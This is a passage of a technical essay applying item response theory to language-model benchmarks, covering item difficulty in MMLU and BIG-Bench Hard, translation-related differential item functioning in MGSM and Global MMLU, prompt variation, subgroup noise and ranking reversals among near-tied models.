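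These results are useful, but they support the item ratings more than the ability profiles. The random forest doesn't use the 18 abilities. The preprint allows for predicting success by comparing a model's profile with an item's demands, but recommends a trained predictor instead. Part of the 0.84 probably also comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, because GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic. The scales also don't yet reach high enough for current models. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, already passed 84% of the items, and few good items were rated 5 or above. In the post *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the co-authors looks forward to extending the method from what a model can do to what it tends to do, which would matter for safety tests.

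### What makes MMLU items hard

Difficulty is much harder to explain within one benchmark than across 20. Paquin and Jain tried to explain it within MMLU using nine features that a program can compute from a question's text, including the length of its longest chain of reasoning steps, the rarity of its words and the share of its words that are names. The table shows how much of the variation in difficulty different kinds of information explained on items not used in the fitting.

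| Information about the item | Variation in difficulty explained |
|---|---|
| Word count | 0.6% |
| Nine features of the question | 3.3% |
| Eight features of the answer options | 6.8% |
| Whole text, as encoded by a small language model | 12.7% |
| Subject alone | 13.5% |
| Whole text and subject | 16.0% |

The subject alone explained about four times as much as the nine features did, and even the best combination left 84% unexplained. Paquin and Jain nevertheless conclude, on evidence that is suggestive at best, that the MMLU average mainly measures fact retrieval and not reasoning.

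They found that the nine features relate to difficulty differently in STEM and non-STEM items. For example, a high density of names makes STEM items harder but makes no difference in non-STEM items. Of the nine contrasts, only this one was significant in their strictest test, which allowed for similarity among items on the same subject. With the same allowance, the joint test of all nine fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

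Paquin and Jain point out that 11 of the 50 models with the best overall averages (22%) would not make the top 50 on STEM items. But the STEM part has only 3,153 items, so its ranking is noisier. Random sets of the same number of items displaced 14% of the top 50, and random groups of 19 whole subjects displaced 22.4%, about the same share as the STEM subjects did. The displacement matters to someone who needs a model for STEM work, but, as Paquin and Jain acknowledge, it isn't independent evidence that STEM items measure a separate ability.

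Their evidence that long chains of reasoning reduce stronger models' performance more weakened in a similar way. The initial correlation between a model's ability and its sensitivity to these chains was −0.77. But simulated models with no such tendency produced a stronger correlation, −0.90, because guessing keeps weak models' scores from falling much. When they accounted for guessing in their statistical model, a small effect remained. One standard deviation more reasoning steps in a question lowered the log-odds of success by 0.30 for an average model and by 0.47 for a model two units higher in ability.

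Multidimensional IRT tests more directly for separate abilities. Paquin and Jain gave each model one ability for STEM items and another for the rest, and estimated the correlation between them at 0.965. Using two abilities predicted held-out answers better than using one. The improvement was tiny, about 0.0003 units of log-likelihood per answer, but far too consistent to be chance. About 84% of the models had STEM and non-STEM abilities within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. Qwen2-72B was an exception, with a STEM ability 0.88 standard deviations higher than its non-STEM ability.

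For most of these 1,000 models, a two-part profile adds little information beyond the average. But the models range from 3 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range inflates correlations, as it did for Epoch AI's general factor. If the models' general level varied only a quarter as much, and the differences between STEM and other subjects stayed the same size, the correlation would be about 0.63. A profile is therefore most informative for choosing among similar models. Researchers have also fitted multidimensional statistical models to HarmBench's safety prompts.

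### A map of models and items

Multidimensional IRT usually requires someone to decide in advance how many abilities there are, and often which items depend on which. A latent-space model makes fewer assumptions. It places models and items as points on a map and lets the answers determine where they go. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, use the formula

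P(pass) = σ(θ + β − d),

where θ is the model's overall level, β is the item's easiness and d is the distance between the two points. If θ + β is 1, a model at a distance of 0.5 from the item passes 62% of the time, and one at a distance of 2 passes 27% of the time. Two models with the same average can therefore sit in different places, each close to the items on which it does unusually well. The axes have no meaning of their own, so an analyst has to look at what neighboring items have in common.

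Luo and colleagues mapped 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Some models with nearly equal total scores were good at different tasks. For example, OpenBuddy and Smaug, two 70-billion-parameter models, differ by only seven correct answers overall, but OpenBuddy is better at ordering adjectives and Smaug is better at a type of logical puzzle.

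The most striking pattern was that items in several tasks split into groups by their correct answer, which had little to do with skills. Navigation, which asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, formed two clusters, one with the 145 items whose answer is "No" and the other with the 105 whose answer is "Yes". The results on Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, show a possible cause of such a split.

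| Model | 122 items with the answer "Yes" | 128 items with the answer "No" | All 250 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0% | 100% | 51% |
| calme | 91% | 92% | 92% |

A profile by task would give BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma about 50% each for this kind of reasoning. But each model probably gave the same answer every time, without reasoning about the questions. The records contain only passes and fails, so Luo and colleagues can't confirm this.

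Luo and colleagues then added a term to the formula for each model's tendency to do well on items with a particular answer. The clustering of yes-or-no items fell from 0.96 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete separation. A version of Phi-3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had totals only 14 answers apart, but on 2,158 items one passed and the other failed. When the researchers left the answer term out of the scores, Phi fell from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

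A second experiment is evidence against reading the new ranking as the true one with a bias removed. Luo and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,399 items from four benchmarks. They compared choosing a model's answer by the probability of the option's label, such as "B", with choosing it by the probability of the option's full text. The labels produced more clustering by correct answer. Yet adjusting the label-based scores for this clustering made their ranking less like the text-based one. Among 17 of the models, the correlation dropped from 0.98 to 0.88.

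The size of the adjustment also depends on modeling choices. If the analysis lets a model's tendency toward "Yes" vary by task, leaving that tendency out moves the typical model by 22 places instead of 61. The map is most useful for suggesting patterns to check against the items, though it does contain information about them. In a separate set of 100 models, after accounting for task and correct answer, adding the map's distances raised the typical probability given to the actual result from about 70% to 72%.

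BBH also raises a doubt about HARMONY's clusters, which depend on a model's predicted answers. On yes-or-no questions, they might partly separate items by whether the model is more likely to answer "Yes" or "No". The clusters matched known subjects fairly well on tests that mixed several subjects, but the HARMONY team did not check this on yes-or-no questions. Grouping items by the meaning of their text instead, with the same groups for every model, gave HARMONY values that correlated with the originals at 0.90, so the overall results probably hold even if some clusters are flawed.

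### Small subgroups and many ways to draw them

Dividing a test into subgroups makes the score for each one less precise than the overall score. HARMONY reports that in MMLU college physics, Qwen3-4B beats the larger Qwen3-14B in electromagnetism by 83% to 67%, despite a lower overall score. But the electromagnetism group has only six items, so the 4B model passed five and the 14B model passed four. A score of five out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

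Noise also makes profiles look more uneven than they are. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of ten subdomains with 20 items each, its best subdomain will average about 86% and its worst about 54%. This affects worst-group accuracy most, because that metric uses only the lowest score. HARMONY can't separate noise from real unevenness, since noise also widens the bandwidth. On the physics items, it gave the two Qwen models almost the same value, 0.77 and 0.79. By a chi-square test, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those between the 14B model's subdomains about 22% of the time, but differences as large as the 4B model's only about once in 10,000.

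A profile depends on how the items are grouped. When the HARMONY team switched from model-specific groups to groups based on the meaning of the text, the value for a given model and benchmark changed by 0.11 on average, about as much as the difference between biology (0.85) and physics (0.75) averaged over five Qwen models. Grouping the same answers by subject, skill, format, answer key or level of demand would give a different profile each time. Rankings can also change, as they do between the categories of BenchHub, a collection that sorts items from many benchmarks by subject and skill.

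Having so many ways to divide the results makes selective reporting easier than it is with a single average. If two models are equally good and a developer compares them in ten independent subdomains, its own model has a 22% chance of a statistically significant lead in at least one. Trying five ways of dividing the items could raise that chance to as much as 72%, though it would be lower in practice because the divisions overlap. An evaluator can guard against this by fixing the subgroups before seeing any results and reporting every subgroup's score, along with the number of items in each.

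Partial pooling deals with the noise. It moves each subgroup's score toward the model's overall average, and moves small subgroups the most. The pooled estimate is

estimate = m + v(s − m), with v = τ² / (τ² + e²),

where m is the overall average, s is the subgroup's observed score, e is its standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true scores across subgroups. A large subgroup has a small standard error, so v is close to 1 and its score hardly moves. The table applies the formula to the six electromagnetism items.

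| | Overall physics score | Observed in electromagnetism | Pooled, if τ is 10 points | Pooled, if τ is 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 83% | 64% | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 67% | 69% | 68% |

If true scores differ moderately between subdomains, the larger model is probably better at electromagnetism after all. If they differ as much as the 4B model's results suggest, the smaller model still leads, but by 6 points instead of 17. An analyst can estimate τ from the data, but seven subdomains are too few to estimate it precisely. Reporting the pooled scores under more than one plausible value of τ is therefore better than relying on an undisclosed software default. Paquin and Jain's two-ability model pools automatically, because it treats each AI model's two abilities as draws from a joint distribution and estimates their correlation from all 1,000 models.

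Pooling is a poor way to find real exceptions. If the 4B model were unusually strong in electromagnetism, the formula would hide most of that strength, since six items are too few to distinguish it from luck. An evaluator would need about 230 items on electromagnetism alone to reduce the standard error to 3 points for a model that passes 70% of the time. That is more than twice the number of items in the whole college physics test.

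## Translated and reworded questions: a flawed item or a weaker ability?

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the gap between GPT-5's English and French scores in grade-school mathematics came from flaws in the test. The test was Multilingual GSM (MGSM), a set of 250 English problems that professional translators put into ten other languages. GPT-5 initially scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. When the model wrote "2.000" for two thousand, the grading program read the dot as a decimal point, and fixing this raised the French score to 90.0%. Some translations were also wrong. One German problem asked how many girls were in the scouts, where the English asked how many were not. After both corrections, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English.

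Other gaps remained on the corrected test. GPT OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English. GPT-5 solved 98.4% of the same Swahili problems, so the smaller model's lower score probably reflects weaker ability in Swahili rather than flawed questions.

However, the correction procedure treats a strong model's failure as a sign of a faulty item, when it could instead reflect a weaker ability. Peter and colleagues looked for translated problems that most strong models failed, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again, and repeated this or reworded the original until models could solve them. The strong models' near-perfect scores are therefore partly a result of the procedure. The errors the researchers list are clear, though, and their repair of the grading program involved no such selection.

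### What the answers cannot settle

The log-odds that a model passes an item in a given language are

log-odds = θ(model, language) − b(item, language).

Adding the same constant to every model's ability and every item's difficulty in Swahili changes no prediction. This is why a weaker model and a clumsy translator were indistinguishable in the four-item example in the first section. More models and more items don't help. Chen and colleagues note that if discriminations are the same in both groups, this constant is the only ambiguity in a test of three or more items, so one item known to be equally hard in both languages would resolve it. Wallin and Huang show that if discriminations can also change, the unit of the scale is undetermined too, so the analyst has to fix two numbers.

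Giving both versions to the same models doesn't show whether the item is flawed or the ability is weaker, because a model's ability may itself depend on the language. We can still draw some conclusions from the answers. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer change as follows from English to Swahili.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Model B | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Item 2 became one logit harder relative to item 1, and model B lost half a logit more than model A. Both statements hold whatever constant the analyst adds to the abilities and difficulties. But the same results would occur if item 1 kept its difficulty and A's ability fell by 0.5 logits, or if A's ability stayed the same and translation made the items 0.5 and 1.5 logits harder. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about what stayed fixed.

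### Holding some items fixed

Dhar and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the items stayed fixed. They tested 102 models on MGSM in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 items from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven languages. They then fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter formulas separately in each language, and for Global MMLU also in each of six subject domains.

Kendall's W can measure how well item properties carry over across languages. It is 1 when the items rank in the same order in every language.

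| Item property | MGSM | Global MMLU, by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (one-parameter model) | 0.54 | 0.51 to 0.66 |
| Guessing floor (three-parameter model) | 0.41 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Discrimination (two-parameter model) | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.32 |

Unrelated orders would give a W of about 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven, so discrimination barely carries over between languages. Noise is not the main reason, because discriminations estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.61 on average within one language, compared with 0.10 between languages.

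The DIF test used the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages as anchors. On MGSM, that left 187 items to test in each language against English. On average, 48.3% of them shifted significantly in difficulty, and the mean absolute shift across all tested items was 1.14 logits. On Global MMLU, 31.8% shifted significantly, and the mean absolute shift was 1.50 logits. If a model passes an item half the time, a shift of 1.14 logits changes its pass rate to 24% or 76%. The flagged items shifted more, by about two logits, or 38 percentage points.

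The shifts were spread unevenly across languages. On Global MMLU, the share of flagged items ranged from 21% in Spanish to 27% in Japanese, but was 69% in Swahili. On MGSM, Swahili and Telugu tied for the highest share, at 63%. Science items were also less stable than Dhar and colleagues suggest. They found that STEM and medical items kept their order of difficulty better than the rest, but in their breakdown STEM has the highest share of shifted items, at 45%, compared with 24% in the humanities. An item can shift by a logit and keep its rank if the items ranked next to it differ enough in difficulty.

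Global MMLU has a larger average shift than MGSM but a smaller share of flagged items, probably because of noise. An average of absolute shifts counts every estimation error as a shift. Judging by how well the one-parameter formula fitted, chance alone would produce a mean shift of roughly 0.3 logits on MGSM and 0.5 on Global MMLU. The true shifts are still large, but somewhat smaller than the reported averages.

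### Short tests reused in another language

Evaluators often save money by keeping only a benchmark's most informative items. Under the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), where a is its discrimination and P is the chance of passing. An item with twice the discrimination of an equally hard one can therefore be four times as informative. But information is a poor basis for choosing items for another language, because discrimination carries over so poorly.

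Dhar and colleagues chose half of the items in one language, then checked how closely the models' ranking on those items in another language matched their ranking on the full benchmark. The correlations below are for models left out of the fitting.

| How the half was chosen | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 0.96 | about 0.70 |
| One-parameter model | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Two-parameter model | 0.96 | 0.78 |
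| Three-parameter model | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The formulas did no better than chance on MGSM. The one-parameter model helped a good deal on Global MMLU, though selecting items by their average accuracy worked as well.

Rankings are this stable because a bad translation makes an item harder for every model. Comparisons between languages are less reliable. If the shifts on MGSM are independent, the average shift in a 25-item test has a standard error of about 0.3 logits, or about 7 percentage points for a model that passes half the items. A developer could easily mistake an error of that size for progress in Swahili.

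### How firm the anchors are

The anchors are the weakest part of the study. Dhar and colleagues chose them for their stable ranks in the same answers they later tested, which makes the stated error rates unreliable. Stable ranks also don't guarantee stable difficulty. The anchors probably include too many items from the ends of the order, because a very easy item can move in only one direction, and the difficulty of these items is the hardest to estimate precisely. If translation made every item one logit harder, the ranks would stay the same, and Dhar and colleagues would wrongly attribute the whole loss to weaker ability.

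The two scales may also differ in their unit, and shifting one by a constant does not correct a difference in spread. If the Swahili difficulties were spread 70% as widely as the English ones, an item two logits harder than the typical anchor in English would be only 1.4 logits harder in Swahili. It would appear to have become 0.6 logits easier, even though nothing specific to that item had changed.

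Chen and colleagues show that an analyst doesn't need known anchors if more than half of the items have no DIF. This condition seems to hold in the European languages. In Swahili and Telugu, however, the flagged items make up 47% of all 250 MGSM problems, assuming the anchors have no DIF, and in Swahili they make up about 52% of Global MMLU. A method that relies on most items having no DIF could therefore give wrong results in the languages where evaluators most need it.

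The models were also small, with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and many may have failed nearly everything in some languages. The fit hints at this, because the one-parameter formula typically gave the actual result a probability of 75% in Telugu and 61% in Spanish, as one would expect if most Telugu answers were predictable failures. When only ten models in a hundred pass an item, its estimated difficulty depends on those ten. Some failures may also have little to do with mathematics, since a benchmark would score an invalid answer as wrong. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models gave no valid answer to 17% of questionnaire items in English and 9% in Chinese.

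The shifts remain despite this. Peter and colleagues found real translation errors in MGSM, and Dhar and colleagues used the original translations. But the study is better evidence that items shift relative to one another than that the share of flawed items is 48% rather than 30% or 60%.

### Holding every item fixed

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice and assumed that an item is equally hard in every language, so that any change in a model's results between languages is a change in its ability. They tested 79 models in English and 13 other languages to find out whether models can use local cultural knowledge better in the local language or in English.

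Their design compares two kinds of question. The culture-neutral ones come from Global MMLU and require no local knowledge. The cultural ones come from regional tests, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. For each kind, Zhang and colleagues subtracted a model's ability in English from its ability in the local language. The first gap measures general proficiency, and the second measures proficiency and cultural access together:

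knowledge gap = gap on cultural questions − gap on neutral questions.

On the neutral questions, no model did better in the local language, and the average gap was −0.79 logits. On the cultural questions, the average gap was +0.48 in Chinese and +0.42 in French but negative in many other languages. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs and averaged about 0.75 logits across languages. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models usually have better access to cultural knowledge in the local language, but that weak command of the language hides this advantage.

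That conclusion depends heavily on equal difficulty, because the neutral questions were translated from English into the local language and the cultural ones from the local language into English. Suppose translation always makes a question harder by t logits. The neutral gap is then t too low and the cultural gap t too high, so the knowledge gap is 2t too high. A loss of 0.38 logits in each direction, enough to lower a pass rate from 50% to 41%, would account for the entire average knowledge gap.

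Losses of that size are quite possible. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on the same items in a human translation and in one made by a language model. The models did better on the language model's translation in all 23 pairs of benchmark and language. Their average rose from 94.1% to 97.7% on Belebele, a reading test, and from 81.2% to 87.1% on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. These gains are about 1.0 and 0.45 in log-odds.

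Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check the English versions and kept only those rated good. Before this filtering, between 0% and 7% had serious errors. The check is a decent safeguard for the cultural questions, and the translator was a language model, so the loss from translating them may be small. They report no such check of their own on the neutral questions.

The direction of the shifts also matters. If a third of the items move by two logits, half of them up and half down, the errors mostly cancel. They would hardly affect the average over 2,058 neutral questions, and even over the 73 Japanese cultural questions they would add a standard error of only about 0.14 logits. But if nearly four in five of the shifted items became harder in translation, on both sides, the average knowledge gap would disappear. Dhar and colleagues report the size of the shifts but not their direction,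 so their results can't rule this out.

Guessing could also inflate the gap. All the questions are multiple choice, but the one-parameter model has no floor for guessing, and the study includes AI models with accuracies as low as 35%. Suppose working in the local language lowers an AI model's ability by one logit on every question, and guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. On questions two logits below its original ability, its pass rate drops from 91% to 80%, which is a loss of 0.94 logits under the one-parameter model. On questions one logit above its original ability, the rate drops from 45% to 34%, a loss of only 0.47 logits. If the cultural questions are the harder ones, their smaller measured loss will look like an effect of cultural knowledge.

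The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because all the models in a language answered the same translations. An error in those translations would shift every model's result in the same direction.

Comparing models avoids this problem, because a shift in difficulty that affects all models equally cancels out. Zhang and colleagues found a knowledge gap in Chinese of 1.44 logits for models from China and 0.74 for the others. For Arabic, the gap was 1.25 for models from the United Arab Emirates and 0.65 for the rest, and for French it was 1.05 for home models and 0.75 for the rest. There were only six, two and three home models respectively, but these comparisons are the most convincing results in the paper. Results were less consistent for models that developers had adapted to one language. Two Greek models and a Polish one had larger gaps than general models in the same language, while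 a Persian and an Arabic one had slightly smaller gaps.

Open-ended questions, which leave little room for guessing, provide some support for the idea that models retrieve local knowledge better in the local language. For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers wrote 500 questions in each of 31 languages about locally relevant topics, and people translated them into English. The three best models scored 3 to 6 points higher in the original language. Both versions of Mixtral scored lower in it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 24 points higher, though that gap may be partly an artifact because chat models often broke the required answer format in English. If translation made the questions harder, the advantage of 3 to 6 points is an overestimate. Some models, especially those built for the local language, probably do retrieve local knowledge better in it. The claim that nearly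 all models do so depends as much on assuming that the translated questions were equally hard as it does on the results.

### Prompts as groups

Rewording a question within one language raises the same problem, with far more versions to compare. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues varied the instructions, answer-option labels, delimiters and other features of benchmark prompts, producing thousands of combinations. A 2026 University of Washington dissertation, *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, treats each combination as a group in a DIF test and analyzes five open-weight models under 6,005 prompt configurations.

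PrismEval, the dissertation's method, models each prompt feature as a main effect and the remaining variation as random effects for particular items. Suppose that numbering the options instead of lettering them lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.3 on average, but by 1.1 on one item. The main effect of numbering is then the 0.3 drop, and the other 0.8 is specific to that item. Such random effects are ordinarily assumed to average zero, which serves the same purpose as anchors in other DIF tests. The dissertation acknowledges that a prompt can change difficulty and capability at once, and the average drop of 0.3 could reflect a change in either.

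Scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. Only a few tasks had unusual shifts of their own, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. This result isn't comparable with the one for translation, because five models are enough to detect only large shifts and the estimation method shrinks weak effects. It therefore doesn't show that rewording damages items less than translation does.

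In practice, this ambiguity matters less for prompts than for languages. Few people care how well a model does specifically when the answer options are numbered, so an evaluator can average over many prompt variations and report the spread. But a Swahili speaker needs to know how well the model does in Swahili, which an average over languages would hide.

### What would decide it

A bilingual expert can often see what is wrong with an item. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an Icelandic version of a school science question that was only half translated and had the wrong word for "protist". Reviewers should receive flagged and unflagged items mixed together and unlabelled. If they found faults in 40% of the flagged items and 10% of the others, bad translation would be a likely cause of many shifts. If the two rates were equal, the cause would more likely lie in the models.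 For example, a word might rarely occur in their Swahili training text. Review alone isn't enough, because real errors can be harmless. One MGSM translation turned Tuesday into Thursday, but most models still inferred the intended meaning and solved the problem.

Translating the flagged items again is a more direct test, provided that the evaluator also retranslates some unflagged ones. Items chosen for extreme shifts tend to look less extreme the second time, even if the new translation is no better. Scores also depend on the translator. Language models' translations raised scores in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, perhaps because those translations stay close to the English, while in MultiLoKo replacing human translations with Google Translate lowered every model's average by 2% to 34%. A higher score doesn't prove that a translation is better. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from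 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) found that model rankings on human-translated MMLU items matched people's chatbot preferences better than rankings on machine-translated items did.

Questions written in the target language avoid translation. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, used them to check translated MMLU in five Nordic and Baltic languages with 29 models. Agreement was highest with a native test that covered a similar school curriculum, which put about 94% of model pairs in the same order as translated MMLU. For a test of facts about Sweden, the figure was about 75%, though that test was also the only one with open answers. Translated items thus seem to substitute fairly well for native ones on shared subjects but poorly on local facts. Because the native questions differ from the translated ones, however, the comparison doesn't show whether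 any particular item became harder in translation.

The most useful native questions would have no cultural content, but Zhang and colleagues' design includes none of these. They should be easy to find, since native speakers judged 78 of 100 Estonian items in Thellmann and colleagues' sample to be culture-neutral. An evaluator could translate such questions from Estonian into English and compare them with neutral questions translated from English into Estonian. If g is the model's true ability in Estonian minus its true ability in English, and t is the loss in translation, the gap is g − t on questions written in English and g + t on questions written in Estonian. Gaps of −0.8 and −0.4 would mean that the model is 0.6 logits less able in Estonian and that translation loses 0.2 logits, assuming the loss is the same in both directions. If translation lost that much in every language, Zhang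 and colleagues' average knowledge gap would shrink from 0.75 logits to 0.35.

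## Whether uneven items change which model ranks higher

Suppose model A answers 702 of a benchmark's 1,000 items correctly and model B answers 698. On the 500 items with the least DIF, B ranks higher, with 353 correct to A's 342. A's overall lead comes from the other 500 items, where it gets 360 right and B gets 345.

A reversal like this could easily be luck. Suppose A alone passes 102 of the items, B alone passes 98, and they do equally well on the other 800. B would lead in about 36% of random draws of 500 items. It would lead by 11 or more in only about 4%, so the low-DIF items look unusual, but one pair of models is weak evidence. An analyst needs to compare many pairs, both on low-DIF items and on random sets of the same size.

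### Near ties on five benchmarks

Zheng and Yang made this comparison with tables of pass/fail results from *RouterEval* (2025), a collection for studying how to route questions to suitable models. The tables cover 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark. Zheng and Yang kept models from five families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) and split the accounts that had published them into two halves.

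Working in one half, they first estimated several abilities for each model, without using the family labels. They chose the number of abilities by how well it predicted answers held back from the fitting, which led to 8 for WinoGrande and 128 for MMLU and BBH. They then fitted

log-odds of passing = η + β + δ,

where η is the contribution of the model's abilities on that item, β is the item's easiness, and δ is any advantage or disadvantage that the model's family still has. An item's DIF is the gap between the highest and lowest δ. If δ is 0.6 for Qwen and −0.4 for Gemma, with the other families in between, the item's DIF is 1 logit.

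Zheng and Yang sorted the items into cells by subject or task and by easiness, and kept the half of each cell with the least DIF. Selecting the items with the least DIF overall might have left a test with more history and fewer hard questions. They weighted the kept items so that every cell counted as much as before, and refined the selection by purification. They selected items using models from half of the owners and scored the other half's models on the resulting test, then swapped the halves, so no owner's models influenced the choice of items that scored them. For comparison, they drew 1,000 random subtests with the same number of items from each cell.

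The table covers pairs of models that come from different owners and families and scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark. In HellaSwag, the only benchmark not introduced earlier, models choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
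| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 points |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 points |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 points |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 points |

On the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random subtests reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF items did. On MMLU-Pro, which model in a near-tied pair led on the full benchmark predicted the leader on the low-DIF items barely better than chance. On WinoGrande, the low-DIF items reversed no more pairs than random subtests did. WinoGrande has only 1,267 items, so even a random half of it reverses a third of the near ties.

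The overall order barely changed. The correlation (Kendall's tau) between the full and low-DIF rankings ranged from 0.900 to 0.948 across the five benchmarks. Tau is roughly the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse, so 0.92 means that about 96% keep it and 4% reverse. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite this study, since most pairs keep their order but nearly tied models can switch places.

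### How much of the effect is DIF

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, which depends on how the analysis adjusts for ability. Zheng and Yang's main method approximates the abilities with a matrix decomposition. When they fitted a multidimensional IRT model directly, the excess on the four benchmarks fell from 16.9–28.6 points to 7.5–23.1, including a drop from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU. WinoGrande's excess was 2.7 points and still not significant.

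DIF between families also can't explain all of the excess reversals. Two Qwen models share the same δ on every item, so removing the items that favor or penalize Qwen should hardly affect their order. But on the same four benchmarks, near-tied pairs within a family reversed about 10 points more often on low-DIF items than on random ones. Pairs from different families showed an additional effect of 6.7 points on BBH and 18.0 on MMLU-Pro, with the other two benchmarks in between. Zheng and Yang did not repeat this comparison with the direct IRT model, under which BBH's whole excess was 7.5 points, so the family-specific part of the excess is uncertain.

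One likely cause of the reversals within families is that items with high DIF also call on unusual combinations of abilities. Removing them would change the mix of abilities tested, even if each subject keeps its share. Zheng and Yang tried to test this by replacing low-DIF items with others that made similar demands. But under their stricter matching rules, they found close substitutes for less than 0.3% of the low-DIF items by weight on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH. That was too few to tell whether the effect would disappear.

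Other checks support the original finding. An excess of 14.2 to 24.0 points remained when the random subtests were also matched on how well their items separated strong models from weak ones. This matching was needed because the low-DIF items might have been worse at separating models, which would make reversals more common. The excess on the four benchmarks also remained when Zheng and Yang omitted each family in turn or kept only one model per owner and family. The DIF was partly reproducible. Of the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half of the owners, 31% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other half, compared with 20% expected by chance.

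No model family gained on every benchmark. Scoring the same Gemma models by low-DIF items raised their average by 2.0 points on MMLU and lowered it by 0.5 points on HellaSwag. The study therefore does not support the idea that popular benchmarks generally inflate one developer's scores.

Zheng and Yang also couldn't say what the flagged items have in common. They paired 250 high-DIF items with 250 others from the same cells and had two language models label each for ten features, such as quantitative reasoning, negation and wordplay. These annotators didn't know which items the analysis had flagged, unlike the chemistry experts who studied the chatbots' exam answers. None of the features was reliably more or less common in the high-DIF items. One annotator found spatial or temporal reasoning 9.6 points less common in them, but the other put the difference at 0.8 points. The cause could still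 be a narrower feature or one that isn't visible in the text, such as whether a question appeared in a model family's training data.

### Why low-DIF items are not the better test

Zheng and Yang rightly reject presenting the low-DIF ranking as the corrected one. In the opening example, A's advantage on the other 500 items could come from a skill that belongs in the benchmark or from leaked answers. The scores can't show which, just as they couldn't for the diagram items in the chemistry example. In Zheng and Yang's study, the content labels didn't show it either.

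Low DIF also means only that an item behaves like the others. If a leak made every item easier for one family by the same amount, no item would stand out, and that family would keep its full advantage on the low-DIF half. The choice of sound items can be arbitrary too, because the same answers can support two different sets equally well, as *A different view on DIF* (2010) points out.

Researchers have argued for years about whether uneven items change the country rankings in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Kreiner and Christensen (2014), in *Analyses of Model Fit and Robustness*, reanalyzed the 2006 reading results and found very strong evidence of differential item functioning (DIF) and no support for the claim that the ranking was robust. *Monitoring Countries in a Changing World* (2017) used a method that lets items behave differently in different countries. This method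 fitted PISA's reading data better than the official one, but the two produced nearly identical rankings.

These results conflict less than they appear to. The 2017 method defines reading literacy as performance on a large set of items, and uses statistical models to predict students' answers to items they weren't given. An item that is unusually hard in one country stays in the set and lowers that country's score. Allowing for DIF needn't change any country's rank if DIF is part of what the test is meant to measure, but it can change ranks a good deal if the analyst treats it as an error to remove.

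Removing differential item functioning (DIF) also requires choices that can affect the ranking. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Analysis of Large-scale Item Response Data under Measurement Non-invariance*, warn that the order of countries may depend heavily on which one serves as the reference group. They also point out that PISA lowered its cut-off for flagging an item as misfitting in a country from 0.3 in 2015 to 0.12 in 2022 without a clear explanation. A leaderboard that published only low-DIF scores would have to make the same choices with far fewer test-takers.

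### Science against art and sports

Rankings can also change without any DIF. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026), the paper that introduces BenchHub, tested 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 English items sorted by subject. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) swapped order between science and the art and sports category.

A swap like this only requires models to have different strengths. Suppose every item has a difficulty of 0 for every model. Model C has an ability of 1 in science and 0 in art and sports, and model D has an ability of 0.5 in science and 0.5 in art and sports.

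| | Science items | Art and sports items |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | 73% | 50% |
| Model D | 62% | 62% |

C leads in science and D leads in art and sports, but each item works the same way for both models, because the same formula with the same difficulty gives all four pass rates. The BenchHub comparison can't detect differential item functioning (DIF) because it doesn't match models on ability or compare groups on the same item.

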